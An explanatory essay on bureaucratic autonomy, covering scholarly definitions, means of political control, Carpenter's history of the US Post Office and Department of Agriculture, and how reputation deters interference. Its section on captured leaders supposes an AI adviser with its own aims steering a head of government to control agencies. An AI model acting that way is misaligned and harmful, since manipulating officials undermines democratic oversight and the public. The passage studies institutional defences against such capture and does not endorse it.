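# Bureaucratic autonomy: how agencies gain independence from political leaders, and whether AI would weaken it

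## What bureaucratic autonomy is and how leaders control agencies

Bureaucratic autonomy is a government agency's ability to act over time on goals it formed itself, without politicians, interest groups or courts checking or reversing it. The term comes from political science and public administration, and scholars apply it to bodies as different as forest services, drug regulators, central banks and armies. Each of these formally answers to what political scientists call a principal, a person or body entitled to direct an agency, such as a president, a minister or a legislature.

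In a lecture that Moynihan excerpted in *Fukuyama's Defense of the Deep State*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama points out that authority often runs from officials to politicians, because officials have the detailed knowledge and end up telling politicians what a policy requires. In the simplest democratic theory, by contrast, voters instruct politicians and politicians instruct agencies.

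Much of the literature works from, or argues with, a definition by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studied three US departments from the Civil War to the 1920s. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) says autonomy occurs when officials act on their own wishes and politicians and organised interests defer to them, even though those groups would prefer some other action or none. His fuller definition, which Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon discuss in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, requires "sustained patterns of action" that elected authorities, organised interests and courts will not check or reverse, so a single act of defiance does not count. An agency does not need the power to give politicians orders, because autonomy, Carpenter writes, "lies less in fiat than in leverage". He names three conditions for autonomy (distinct preferences,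 unusual organisational capacity and political legitimacy) and illustrates them with the history of the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture.

### Autonomy and discretion

Discretion is a narrower thing: the room for choice that a law or a superior has deliberately given an agency.

Suppose a head teacher tells a school cook to make lunch for 300 children on a fixed budget and leaves the menus to her. She has discretion over the menus, which the head can take back at any time by writing them himself. Now suppose the cook decides that the school should get rid of its fizzy-drinks machine, although nobody gave her a say in the matter. She has run the kitchen for fifteen years, the parents trust her and the school doctor is on her side. The head would rather keep the income, but he decides it isn't worth a fight and gives way. The next year he gives way again over the length of the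 lunch break. The cook has autonomy because she sets her own goals and the head, who could overrule her, keeps choosing not to.

Many scholars don't clearly distinguish autonomy from discretion. In their review *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2023), Katherine Bersch and Francis Fukuyama treat autonomy as the degree of discretion that principals should grant. Carpenter instead argues that discretion is part of the contract between politicians and the agency they set up, whereas an autonomous agency can influence the contract.

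The history of delegation gives him some support. In *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a reply to the political scientist Samuel Kernell, Carpenter cites David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's study of every act by which the US Congress delegated power to agencies between 1947 and 1992. In 79 percent of cases, Congress gave the task to an existing agency. Such an agency already has staff, allies and policy views while legislators are drafting the law, so it can lobby over its own instructions. Formal models of delegation mostly assume instead that politicians create the agency and write its mandate at the same time.

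### Five means of control, and money

Bersch and Fukuyama list five ways principals control agencies, drawn from US administrative law, and Fukuyama's lecture gives American examples of each.

- Procedures fixed in advance. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 obliges an agency to announce a proposed rule and take public comments on it. The statutes that govern particular agencies add further steps.
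- Review afterwards. Congress can call officials to hearings, and courts can strike decisions down. How hard the courts look varies with legal doctrine: after the *Chevron* judgment of 1984 US judges left agencies more room to interpret unclear statutes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*.
- Appointment. A new US administration replaces between 3,000 and 4,000 senior officials, and political appointees are much more common there than in the democracies of Europe or Asia. Appointment reaches where rules cannot, since no rulebook foresees every situation and somebody has to judge the new case.
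- Removal. In the "Decision of 1789" the first Congress accepted that the president had wide latitude to dismiss senior officials. After the Second World War procedural rules made it much harder to dismiss lower-level staff, and some senior posts carry for-cause protection, a legal rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct.
- Ad hoc intervention. This covers the use of emergency powers and one-off acts such as President Trump's clemency for Eddie Gallagher, a Navy SEAL whom a military court had convicted.

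Control over budgets strengthens all five of these controls. An agency can more easily ignore a hostile hearing if the committee that held it does not also set next year's funding. Control over the release of money can even make the formal appropriation irrelevant. Caughey and colleagues cite Scott Desposato's 2001 thesis on Brazil, where the president and state governors could release anything from none to all of the money that legislators had allocated, with almost no legal consequence.

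Countries combine these means differently. Bersch and Fukuyama find that some democracies rely on stronger review afterwards rather than procedures set in advance, while others use appointment and removal instead of either. Comment periods and court cases involve outsiders and take time, whereas a leader can dismiss an official, where the law permits it, with little cooperation from others.

### What an agency needs in order to be autonomous

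An agency that nobody controls may still lack aims of its own or the ability to pursue them. Caughey and colleagues therefore split autonomy into independent goals and policy capacity, and subdivide each. They also treat autonomy as a property of the agency as a whole, not of its relation to one principal, so an agency that is free of the legislature but controlled by an industry does not score highly.

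Imagine a national Bridge Inspectorate with 400 engineers and a legal power to close unsafe bridges.

The agency's goals have to be differentiated, meaning that it forms them through a process that could have produced goals the minister or the haulage firms did not want. An inspectorate meets this test if it sends out its own engineers with their own instruments, but not if it relies on condition reports from the haulage firms, however strong its legal powers. Caughey and colleagues suggest looking for qualified staff, several sources of information, powers to investigate and the money to use them.

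The goals also have to be coherent, meaning that the staff share and endorse them. If the northern office closes every doubtful bridge while the southern office keeps them open to please a local governor, the inspectorate has factions and no common policy. Long careers and leaders promoted from within make coherence more likely, while a large share of political appointees makes it less likely.

A bridge inspectorate's capacity begins with resources, including money, engineers, a broad mandate, a good public image and allies. It also needs freedom from three kinds of interference. The first is a veto, which the minister has if every closure requires his signature. The second is reversal, where the inspectorate can close a bridge alone but the minister can reopen it. The effect of a reversal depends on its speed and scope. If reopening takes eight months, the bridge stays shut in the meantime.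 A court order that reopens one bridge leaves the closure policy in place, but a statute that forbids closures on grounds of age ends it. The third is punishment, where every closure stands but the next budget falls by a third and the director loses her job.

The scheme describes an ideal type, in which each of these conditions is necessary for autonomy. Real agencies meet them to some extent, and Caughey and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

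Freedom from reversal depends heavily on how many principals there are and whether they agree. Suppose the legislature wants the inspectorate to close 10 bridges a year, the president wants 30, each prefers a number nearer its own, and both must consent to overturn the inspectorate's policy. If the inspectorate closes 20, any change that pleases one displeases the other, so the policy stands, as would any number from 10 to 30. If it closes 35, both would agree to lower the number. Formal theorists call the set of policies that principals will not or cannot overturn the zone of acceptance. If a newly elected president also wants 10, the zone shrinks to that single number, and the inspectorate loses its room for manoeuvre even though its statute has not changed.

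Carpenter's definition requires an autonomous agency to want something different from what politicians want. Caughey and colleagues require only that the agency's process could have produced a different goal. They object that Carpenter's own best cases are agencies that changed politicians' minds, and that under his definition an agency would lose its autonomy as soon as it succeeded in doing so. Their version fits better when the concern is a future leader with different wishes, since an agency that agrees with today's minister may or may not hold its course under the next one. The drawback is that nobody can observe a disagreement that has not yet happened.

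### Formal and actual independence

An agency's formal independence is the freedom from direction that the law gives it, while its actual independence is the freedom it has in practice. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Fabrizio Gilardi and Martino Maggetti place regulators on a continuum of independence, with no agency fully at either end. They argue that statutes influence an agency's position but don't fully determine it.

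An agency can be more or less independent in practice than it is in law. *Bureaucratic Politics* (Brierley, Lowande and colleagues, 2023), a review of two decades of research, cites a Swedish study by Dahlström and Holmgren in which agency heads on fixed terms were still more likely to leave after a change of governing party. Kim and Hong found a similar pattern among the heads of state-owned enterprises in South Korea. These departures need not have involved breaking the law, since officials may leave under informal pressure. Carpenter gives the US Interior Department as an example of an agency with wide formal authority but very little political strength. An agency with few legal guarantees can still have considerable freedom if politicians find it too useful or too popular to interfere with.

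Researchers therefore cannot infer actual independence from a statute. Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used appointments of chief executives at West European regulators as a proxy for it. They also note that the usual argument for independent regulators requires legal independence to produce actual independence, actual independence to change decisions, and those changes to improve outcomes. Evidence that one step holds does not show that the next one does.

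### Why a free agency and an obedient one can look the same

Suppose no minister has overruled the Bridge Inspectorate in ten years. Ministers may be afraid to, or the inspectorate may always have done what they wanted. Caughey and colleagues call this problem observational equivalence and take it from the political scientists Kiewiet and McCubbins. An agent that is never punished because it is perfectly responsive looks identical to one that nobody can punish. Credible threats make the problem worse, because an inspectorate that fears a budget cut enough will never provoke one, and the record will show neither a cut nor a dispute.

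A common way around this problem is to study what an agency does after control of Congress or the presidency changes hands. If its decisions shift, researchers infer political control. This method works only for publicly contested issues, so it misses quiet intimidation. And if the agency's decisions don't change, it may have persuaded the new politicians to agree with it, which Caughey and colleagues regard as the deepest form of autonomy. They recommend also studying open clashes, and they accept a count of reversals only as a rough first measure.

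Surveys can measure autonomy without a clash between an agency and politicians. CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy* summarises a paper in which Bersch and Fukuyama used a 2018 survey of more than 3,200 Brazilian federal officials. They measured independence from politicians separately from discretion, meaning how loose the rules are. The more independent officials thought their agency was, the better they rated its work, while ratings were highest where discretion was moderate. But the independence and quality scores are both officials' perceptions, and about 60 percent of the respondents were political appointees, so the survey is better evidence of how officials see their agencies than of how well the agencies perform.

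### The democratic objection and the captured leader

Voters can remove a president but not a chief forester. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, James Q. Wilson writes that one way power may gather undesirably in bureaucratic hands is for an administration to grow so large that it is immune from popular control. The worst historical cases include the highly capable and autonomous militaries of Imperial Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second, which took over foreign policy making from the political authorities, as Fukuyama (2013) describes in *What Is Governance?*

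Autonomy is usually defended on the grounds that it improves performance. Leaders cannot specify the thousands of decisions a government makes each day, and few people want politicians certifying drugs or scheduling aircraft maintenance. Brierley and colleagues cite work on the civil services of Ghana and Nigeria in which more staff autonomy was associated with higher rates of project completion, and a study in Pakistan in which procurement officers performed better once they had more autonomy. Fukuyama argues that the quality of government first rises with autonomy and then falls, and that more capable agencies can safely have more. He also thinks autonomy should depend on the subject. In the Covid pandemic, he argues, health officials should have had a large say but not the final word on the trade-off between health, schooling and jobs, because they will typically put health first.

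So far, this section has assumed that leaders act on their own wishes. A captured leader is a head of government or other senior official whose decisions are steered by someone else, such as a foreign paymaster, a small inner circle, or an AI adviser with its own aims. Whoever steers the leader gains all of the leader's means of controlling agencies. A captor who wants a failing bridge kept open can have the minister order it, replace the agency's director or cut its budget, and each act may be lawful. But the captor can only get what agencies are willing to do for the minister. An inspectorate with its own engineers and allies might refuse, or delay for months while others notice, whereas one that relies on the minister's office for information might never see a reason to resist.

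The same inspectorate could just as easily obstruct a minister who had won election on a promise to keep rural bridges open and had weighed the risk honestly. People who worry more about captured leaders can argue that obedience is only as good as the orders, and that a state has a single point of failure if every agency immediately follows one person's word. People who worry more about obstruction of elected leaders can answer that officials who dislike a policy will be quick to suspect that the leader is mentally unfit or under someone else's control, and that elections mean little if the losing side's policy survives inside the agencies. The agency's conduct can't settle the dispute, because officials may use the same memos and delays to resist either kind of leader. Law helps in part, because an official who refuses an illegal order relies on a limit that binds every leader. No such test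 exists for orders that are harmful but lawful, so any added protection against captured leaders there also takes some control away from voters.

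## How the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture won independence

Between the Civil War and the late 1920s, the US Post Office and the Department of Agriculture repeatedly got policies that powerful politicians had opposed. The Department of the Interior, which looked better equipped than either, hardly ever did. Carpenter compares the three to find out why, using more than 50,000 pages of original documents, including data on more than 7,000 civil servants.

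At the start of this period, politicians gave government jobs to people who had worked for their party, and the parties collected donations from those employees in return. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace this patronage system with hiring on merit, and by 1921 merit rules covered more than 80 percent of federal civilian staff.

Carpenter argues that merit hiring wasn't enough to make agencies independent. Presidents still chose the heads of agencies, interest groups could influence those choices, and Congress and the courts could still restrict what agencies did. Merit hiring did improve the work, but an office can work better without developing goals that differ from those of Congress. *Strengthening State Capacity*, a study of post offices in more than 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905, found that reformed offices made fewer delivery errors, had lower unit costs, handled more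 mail per worker and lost fewer staff.

### Three conditions and a usual order of events

The first of Carpenter's three conditions is that an agency has distinct preferences, which his book calls political differentiation. Nobody could predict what such an agency wants just by knowing what a party, a congressional committee or an industry wants.

The agency also needs unique organisational capacity, meaning its staff can spot a problem, try out a solution and run it on a large scale better than anyone else in government.

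Finally, the agency needs political legitimacy, which means that politicians and organised groups believe it can solve problems they care about. Carpenter stresses that it must offer something politicians can't easily get elsewhere, or they will stop deferring to it. Its supporters must also come from several parties, regions and classes, because a governing party can safely ignore an agency whose supporters all vote for the other side.

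The innovators were usually bureau chiefs, who ran specialist divisions under a politically appointed secretary. *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), a summary of Carpenter's book on the law blog Legal Planet, says these mid-level officials conceived the new policies and often succeeded despite indifference or opposition in Congress.

A bureau chief who stays for ten or twenty years can start with a trial that is too small for Congress to worry about. The bureau publishes the results, and the trial gains users who want it to continue. The chief takes the results to clubs, professions, trade bodies and newspapers that may agree on little else. By the time a bill comes to a vote, members of Congress are hearing from its supporters in their own districts and their own party, so voting against it is politically risky. The resulting law often authorises something the bureau already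 does.

### The Post Office

In the 1880s the Post Office was an unlikely candidate for independence from political leaders. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, it had more patronage jobs than all other departments combined and ran million-dollar deficits every year.

The department had already made an important change to how it sorted mail. Clerks used to sort letters in large distribution offices, where the mail waited between trains. From 1864, postal officials put clerks on the trains to sort along the way, because they wanted faster mail and a skilled staff. The clerks had to memorise thousands of offices and connections, and the department tested them on these. Local offices that lost the sorting work resisted the change, as did party managers who wanted the clerkships for their own people. Merchants and railways, which Carpenter counts among the department's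 keenest lobbyists, gained from quicker mail. The change gave the department a national corps of trained sorters, and merit rules covered them from 1889.

Postal officials also wanted to keep material they considered immoral out of the mail. They led the push for the Comstock Act of 1873, which banned mailing obscene material and anything intended for contraception or abortion, and for the Anti-Lottery Law of 1890. The first law is named after Anthony Comstock, the anti-vice campaigner who enforced it for the department. Publishers, free-speech advocates and lottery companies opposed these laws. Prohibitionists, societies for the suppression of vice and anti-abortion doctors in the American Medical Association supported them, and with their help Comstock got Congress to extend his powers several times.

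After 1905, by Carpenter's account, President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn this force against their political opponents, and postal officials refused. This is one of the book's closest parallels to the problem of a captured leader. But the same officials used their policing power to decide what Americans could read and whether they could order contraceptives, and their independence left ordinary users of the mail with little protection from Comstock.

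The department's best-known project was rural free delivery, which brought mail to farm families who had previously collected it from the nearest post office. John Wanamaker, a Philadelphia department-store owner who served as postmaster general from 1889 to 1893, campaigned for free delivery outside the cities, and farm organisations backed him. Congress hesitated over the cost. Many local postmasters also had reason to object, because they kept a shop in the same building and lost customers once mail was delivered to farms. In Carpenter's account, mid-level postal officials kept the project going through the 1890s until Congress made the service permanent in 1902.

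Post Office officials next sought to offer savings accounts at post offices, which bankers' associations wanted to prevent or at least limit. The Panic of 1907 had frightened depositors, and many European immigrants distrusted private banks. The department presented its plan as a way for poorer people to save, and won support from welfare reformers, journalists and farm groups. Congress passed the Postal Savings Act in 1910, and the department then ran savings banks in nearly every post office that handled money orders. Elected politicians also contributed to this victory, because the 1908 Republican platform had endorsed postal savings.

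Parcel post followed in 1912. Private express companies carried most packages and opposed competition from the government. Small-town shopkeepers also opposed parcel post because they feared the big mail-order firms. According to a history of the mails from the Postal Regulatory Commission, which oversees postal rates today, the department championed parcel post and rural America was divided over it. The new law gave the postmaster general unprecedented power to set package prices, and by 1913 the department was taking large amounts of business from private carriers.

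Congress had rejected several of these ideas in the early 1890s because the department was losing money. Carpenter argues that Congress changed its mind as officials reduced the deficit and won allies in the press, in business and among moral reformers. In his account, the department earned its new powers through better management, but a smaller deficit would also have made the ideas more attractive to politicians who already liked them.

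### The Department of Agriculture

Harvey Wiley, head of the Department of Agriculture's Chemistry Bureau, spent twenty years campaigning for a national law against adulterated food and medicine. From 1902 he fed preservatives such as borax to young volunteers and recorded the effects, which made him famous. He and his colleagues sent Congress their data and lectured around the country. Republican Congresses had voted his bill down in the late 1890s and early 1900s, and House Speaker Joseph Cannon opposed it. Manufacturers of patent medicines and preservatives also stood to lose a lot from it.

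More than a hundred organisations came to back Wiley's bill, including the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the American Medical Association, the Grange (a farmers' organisation), the Women's Christian Temperance Union, state food officials and the National Board of Trade. Cannon's allies deserted him one by one, and the Pure Food and Drugs Act passed in 1906. Carpenter writes that Wiley and his colleagues drafted the act themselves, a sharp break with nineteenth-century practice. Roosevelt's request for a food and drug law in December 1905 also helped them, as did Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which turned readers against the meat industry early in 1906.

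Carpenter says Wiley's supporters then defeated attempts to restrict the department, but Wiley did not win every dispute. In 1908 Roosevelt set up a board of outside scientists under the chemist Ira Remsen to review Wiley's findings on additives. The board cleared sodium benzoate, a preservative Wiley wanted to ban, and the department allowed manufacturers to use it. Roosevelt turned to other chemists because he would have had trouble contradicting the country's best-known food chemist on his own authority. This supports Carpenter's view that an agency's position is unstable if politicians can get a convincing alternative elsewhere.

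Gifford Pinchot, the Department of Agriculture's chief forester, wanted control of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Interior Department. He planned to charge for their use and restrict grazing. In 1903 Cannon denounced the proposed transfer on the House floor and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". By 1905 Pinchot had brought together women's clubs, the Audubon Society, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organisations and the National Board of Trade, and had won over members of the House Public Lands Committee who had voted with Cannon in 1903. Congress passed the Transfer Act that year, giving Pinchot control of the reserves.

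Pinchot then imposed fees on loggers, miners and ranchers that the act never mentioned. Western politicians accused him of making law, and one complained that he told people what to want, when Congress was supposed to ask them what they wanted. His bureau was mailing more than 9 million circulars a year. According to Carpenter, Congress could do little to stop him. In 1907, however, it took away the president's power to create new reserves in six western states. Roosevelt and Pinchot rushed through about 16 million acres of new reserves before the law took effect.

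Roosevelt was a close friend of Pinchot's and also wanted the transfer. Pinchot, a bureau chief, therefore beat the Speaker of the House in 1905 with the president's support, which is a smaller achievement than beating both. His position changed once Roosevelt left office.

### Why the Interior Department failed

Carpenter calls the Interior Department perhaps the weakest agency in American politics before the 1930s, even though it controlled vast areas of public land and paid billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans. Its work benefited people in every state and class.

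On pensions, the Interior Department did what congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic, the main veterans' organisation, told it. Congress ignored officials' proposals to centralise the system. The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave the department more than $100 million to irrigate dry western land, with wide discretion over how to spend it. Within a decade the department had lost control of the forests to Pinchot and had wasted so much of the irrigation money that Congress put all the projects under outside review and tightened control of their funds.

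Carpenter thinks Interior's main problem was a lack of legitimacy. Many people received its money and land but did not believe the department had any special ability to solve problems. A veteran who relied on his pension had good reason to defend the payment but no particular reason to defend the officials who sent it. Interior also lacked capacity, as the irrigation projects showed, and Carpenter thinks a strong reputation has to rest on real ability.

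The comparison also rules out some rival explanations. Size doesn't explain which departments won independence, since Agriculture was one of the smallest and the Post Office one of the largest. Scientific credentials don't either, because postal officials had few. Rural support should have favoured Interior, which was well established in the West but didn't gain similar independence.

Legal independence is another poor predictor of autonomy. Congress insulated the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, from party control, but the commission lacked the staff and the will to use its independence. In 1913 Congress doubled the commission's staff and told it to value the assets and liabilities of the whole railway industry. Politicians expected the work to take ten years, but even rough estimates were not ready until 1933. In 1920 Congress asked for a national plan for merging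 railway companies. The commission asked Congress every year from 1926 to 1928 to relieve it of the job, and did not adopt a plan until 1929.

### Taft dismisses Pinchot

William Howard Taft succeeded Roosevelt in March 1909 and inherited Pinchot, a chief forester used to direct access to the president. That year Louis Glavis, an investigator in the Interior Department, accused Interior Secretary Richard Ballinger of helping to advance improper claims to Alaskan coal land. Taft backed Ballinger and let him dismiss Glavis. Members of Pinchot's staff helped Glavis make his case in the press, and Pinchot defended them in a letter to Senator Jonathan Dolliver. Dolliver read the letter aloud in the Senate on 6 January 1910, and Taft dismissed Pinchot the next day.

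The policy survived Pinchot. Taft replaced him with Henry Graves, a forester who had worked under Pinchot and ran the Yale forestry school that Pinchot's family had endowed. The forests stayed in the Department of Agriculture, and ranchers kept paying to graze their animals. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the government's power to prosecute people who grazed sheep in a reserve without a permit, and the Weeks Act allowed the government to buy land for new national forests in the East.

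Taft removed Pinchot as chief in a day, but reversing the policy would have been much harder. The 1905 law had transferred the forests to the Department of Agriculture, so moving them back would have taken an act of Congress. A secretary of agriculture could have dropped the fees, which came from the department's own rules, but he would have faced a trained staff who believed in them and a public that had read about forest conservation for years. Any qualified successor to Pinchot would also have had to come from a small profession that Pinchot had largely built.

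The dismissal also hurt Taft politically. The affair dominated the newspapers for months, Ballinger resigned in 1911, and the quarrel helped split the Republican Party before the 1912 election, in which Roosevelt ran against Taft and both lost.

Taft dismissed Pinchot for insubordination and had no wish to abolish the national forests. His choice of Graves as Pinchot's successor suggests that he wanted the same policy with a more obedient chief. The case shows that a policy can outlast the official who made it, but not whether it would survive a president who wanted it gone. Someone who controlled a leader and wanted to end the policy would look for a chief willing to drop the fees. They would probably also have to replace several layers of staff below him, which takes longer and attracts more attention than a single dismissal.

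### Did Congress drive rural delivery?

In 2001 Samuel Kernell argued that Carpenter had misread the history of rural free delivery, building on an account he and Michael McDonald had published in 1999. In that account, as the history site Bunk summarises it, members of Congress gave up a patronage system that had served them well because they increasingly wanted to offer services to constituents, and patronage was bad at delivering them.

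Kernell notes that in 1890 Congress offered Wanamaker more money for his delivery experiment than he thought he could use. When he came back a year later with good results, Congress ignored him. The Democrats had won the House in between, and Kernell suggests they saw no reason to help a prominent Republican with his favourite project. Wanamaker later called Congress the "real boss" of his department.

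Others also campaigned for farm delivery, including the farm journalist John Stahl, who had done so since the late 1870s. Wanamaker's trials served villages, while Democrats with populist leanings pushed for a service to farms. One of them, Tom Watson of Georgia, got $10,000 for it in 1893.

The department's leaders then refused to spend the money. NALC's *Rural delivery*, a history by the letter carriers' union, reports that the new postmaster general, Wilson Bissell, said he would need at least $20 million, a figure later found to be guesswork. Congress doubled the sum to $20,000 and ordered him to produce a plan, but he still refused. His successor, William Wilson, agreed to try if Congress found more money, and Congress provided $40,000. The first five routes opened in West Virginia, Wilson's home state, on 1 October 1896, about three and a half years after Congress first voted money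 for farm delivery.

Kernell's strongest evidence is the distribution of mail routes after the Republicans took control of both Congress and the presidency. He and McDonald estimated how many routes a congressional district received between 1895 and 1898, depending on its politics. A district whose Republican congressman had just taken the seat from the Democrats by a tiny margin received about 17 routes if he was running again and about 9 if he was not. Districts held by Democrats received between 1 and 4. A congressman's retirement plans don't affect how much farmers need mail, so the gap between 17 and 9 is hard to explain unless postal officials were helping members of Congress keep their seats.

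Kernell reads two other decisions in the same way. In 1898 August Machen, the official in charge of free delivery, required farmers who wanted a route to petition their congressman, who would then endorse the request. Carpenter considers this a clever way to flood Congress with demand, but Kernell thinks it benefited congressmen, who could take credit for every successful petition and blame the department for the rest. In 1901 the department announced that it would close small post offices where routes had replaced them. Carpenter says that postal officials alone proposed this and forced Congress to accept it, whereas Kernell suspects that members were glad to let the department take jobs away from their supporters.

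In *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter replies that Kernell has some of the sequence wrong. Wanamaker set off the petitions in 1891, and their numbers rose and fell rather than flowing in steadily from the farms. They surged only after Machen and a colleague published their call for petitions in 1898. Carpenter also rejects Kernell's claim that Wanamaker had asked for just $10,000. The House chose that sum after Wanamaker asked for money without naming it. After his trials suggested that the service could pay for itself, Wanamaker asked for $6 million, and Congress refused. Carpenter argues that Bissell then ignored the project because Congress had given it too little money to work.

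This defence is fairly convincing about the early 1890s, when Congress would not fund the service on the scale Wanamaker wanted. It doesn't explain the distribution of routes, and Carpenter's own notes partly support Kernell on this point. Carpenter writes that spending on rural delivery barely grew between 1908 and 1912 because the Republicans already had all the routes they wanted, and that it rose afterwards because the Democrats felt they were owed some.

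Carpenter's broader answer is that officials are "politicians of a sort" who have to make deals, so partisan favours do not disprove autonomy. That may be true, but it makes his account very hard to test. If the department serves Congress, Carpenter can say it is building a coalition, and Kernell can say it is following orders. The record does not show who thought of the petition rule.

From 1897 the Republican majority wanted rural delivery and gained votes from it, so by Carpenter's own definition the service's growth after that is weak evidence of autonomy. Kernell does think it was important that the Post Office's staff became much more professional in the 1890s, because otherwise Congress might have considered the scheme too risky to hand over to the department.

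Rural mail delivery also changed politics once it began. *Delivering the Vote* (2016) found that communities with more routes spread their votes across more parties, and that their representatives moved towards rural opinion on issues such as temperance and immigration. These effects appeared only in counties with newspapers. They suggest that a public service can change what politicians want after it starts, whoever started it.

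### How much of Carpenter's account survives

Caughey and colleagues object instead to Carpenter's definition of autonomy, which they think confuses what autonomy is with how agencies get it. They argue that a reputation for unique ability may help an agency become autonomous without being part of what autonomy means.

If the definition of autonomy includes having a coalition, an agency with its own income and strong legal guarantees but no allies isn't autonomous, even if it wins every argument with the government for thirty years. The claim that coalitions produce autonomy would then be true by definition, so no case could count against it.

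There are also real cases that fit Carpenter's conditions badly. Caughey and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's topographical engineers, who had considerable freedom in the early nineteenth century. The engineers controlled information about western territories that few politicians had seen and where few other institutions operated. They lost their freedom when the political mood changed. Caughey and colleagues also cite a study of officials in Mexico and Brazil. The president's protection shielded these officials from pressure in society but left them with no strength of their own against the president.

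The objection is sound, but it weakens the argument only slightly. Carpenter's shorter definition of autonomy mentions only the deference of politicians. Under that definition, capacity and legitimacy are possible causes of autonomy, and the comparison with Interior can test whether they are. The theory also becomes more modest, because other causes, such as a monopoly on information or a protective law, could produce autonomy without a coalition.

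On that reading, the Agriculture cases are stronger evidence of independence than the Post Office cases. Pinchot charged fees that Congress had not planned and western Republicans hated, and the fees remained after he left. The best Post Office example is its refusal to pursue Roosevelt's opponents. Rural delivery is better evidence of the value of competent staff than of independence from Congress.

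Carpenter's evidence comes from three domestic departments in one country, and a president supported several of their best-known victories. He leaves out the armed forces and the State Department because the constitution gives the president more authority over foreign policy. His findings therefore provide little evidence about the agencies that a captured president could use most directly.

In these cases, agencies also needed years to protect themselves. Wiley campaigned for twenty years before he got his law. Pinchot won over a hostile committee in two years, but he already had a staff and the support of his profession and the press. An agency without such a staff and support could not build them in the months after a captured leader takes office.

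## How reputation and outside allies deter interference

Wiley and Pinchot had allies who would fight for them in public, but allies help an agency most when they deter interference without a fight. A president who expects an uproar may drop the idea of overruling an agency before anyone outside his office hears of it. Carpenter's later work examines this deterrence, mainly at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell. He argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's image has been the main source of its power and also one of the main limits on it.

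### Several audiences and four kinds of judgement

An agency's reputation is what its various audiences believe about its abilities, intentions, history and mission. The FDA's audiences include patients, doctors, drug companies, scientists, journalists, judges and members of Congress, and each group sees a different part of the agency's work. According to a review of Carpenter's book in the magazine Asterisk, the public admired the FDA, Congress respected it, the drug industry feared it and scientists broadly accepted it. The industry's fear is useful too, because a company that expects the FDA to spot a careless trial has a reason to run a careful one.

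Carpenter divides an agency's reputation into four sides, which are summarized in *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of his book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The performative side is whether the agency got its decisions right. The technical side is whether it has the knowledge and methods to do so, and the procedural side is whether it followed the steps that law and science require. The moral side concerns its aims and values, such as whether it protects patients.

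One decision can improve some parts of an agency's reputation and damage others. Suppose the FDA approves a cancer drug six months early based on one small trial. Patients' groups see an agency that cares about them. Statisticians think the methods were weak, and a rival company that had to run two large trials thinks it was treated unfairly. If the drug is later found to damage the heart, the general public sees a failure. A slower review would please the statisticians and the rival, but patients would protest.

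The harm from approving a bad drug is also easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. Doctors can often identify people whom a bad drug has harmed, whereas a patient who dies waiting for a good one may never have heard of it. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group hostile to much of the FDA's regulation, argues that reviewers therefore learn to delay approval.

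In 1992 Congress pressed the FDA to work faster, with a law that let it charge companies fees in return for quicker reviews. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter says that a missed deadline mainly damages the agency's reputation, since investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to criticise it. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Daniel Carpenter* page summarises a later study of his, which found that approvals bunched around the deadlines. The FDA satisfied the audiences who wanted speed, but the drugs it approved just before a deadline probably had more safety problems.

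### The price of overruling an agency

In a simplified model, a leader overrules an agency when the gain from doing so is greater than the chance that the agency's allies mobilise, multiplied by the harm they would do to the leader if they did.

In the Bridge Inspectorate example, the minister wants to reopen ten bridges that the inspectorate has closed, which would win him 10 points of political support from haulage firms and rural voters. The engineers' institute, a motoring club, two newspapers and several legislators from his own party support the inspectorate. They have a 60 percent chance of campaigning against him if he reopens the bridges, and he would lose 30 points if they did. His expected loss of 18 points is larger than the 10 points he would gain, so he leaves the bridges closed.

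| The minister's situation | G | p | C as he sees it | p × C | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He judges the allies correctly | 10 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | Leaves the bridges closed |
| He thinks a campaign would be mild | 10 | 0.6 | 12 | 7.2 | Reopens them |
| He hardly cares about losing support | 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | Reopens them |
| He reopens one bridge quietly | 1 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.6 | Reopens it |

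In the second row the allies are as strong as before, but they don't deter the leader because he doesn't know how strong they are. On average he ends up 8 points worse off, and the bridges may carry lorries for months before he backs down. An agency therefore has a reason to show early how much support it has. A new leader who hears only from loyal advisers is more likely to underestimate that support. A leader can also make the opposite mistake and leave a weak agency alone because he overestimates its allies.

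The third row shows the more serious problem. A minister may stop caring about C because he is about to retire, because he doesn't expect to face another fair election, or because the person steering him won't suffer the consequences. The allies can then protect the inspectorate only by stopping the order. If they have a chance q of getting a court or the legislature to reverse it before he benefits, his expected gain falls to 10 × (1 − q). To deter him, they need to bring that below 1.8, so q must be greater than 82 percent. Legislators and allies with good lawyers therefore matter much more in this case than the motoring club and the newspapers.

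The last row shows how a patient leader can avoid a campaign. Ten separate reopenings gain the leader the same 10 points, with an expected loss of 6 points instead of 18, because few people will protest about a single bridge.

Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) argue in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* that a politician who expects a backlash from an agency's admirers may decide against punishing it. They add that a good reputation also reduces scrutiny, because members of Congress mostly investigate an agency when somebody complains, and a popular agency attracts fewer complaints.

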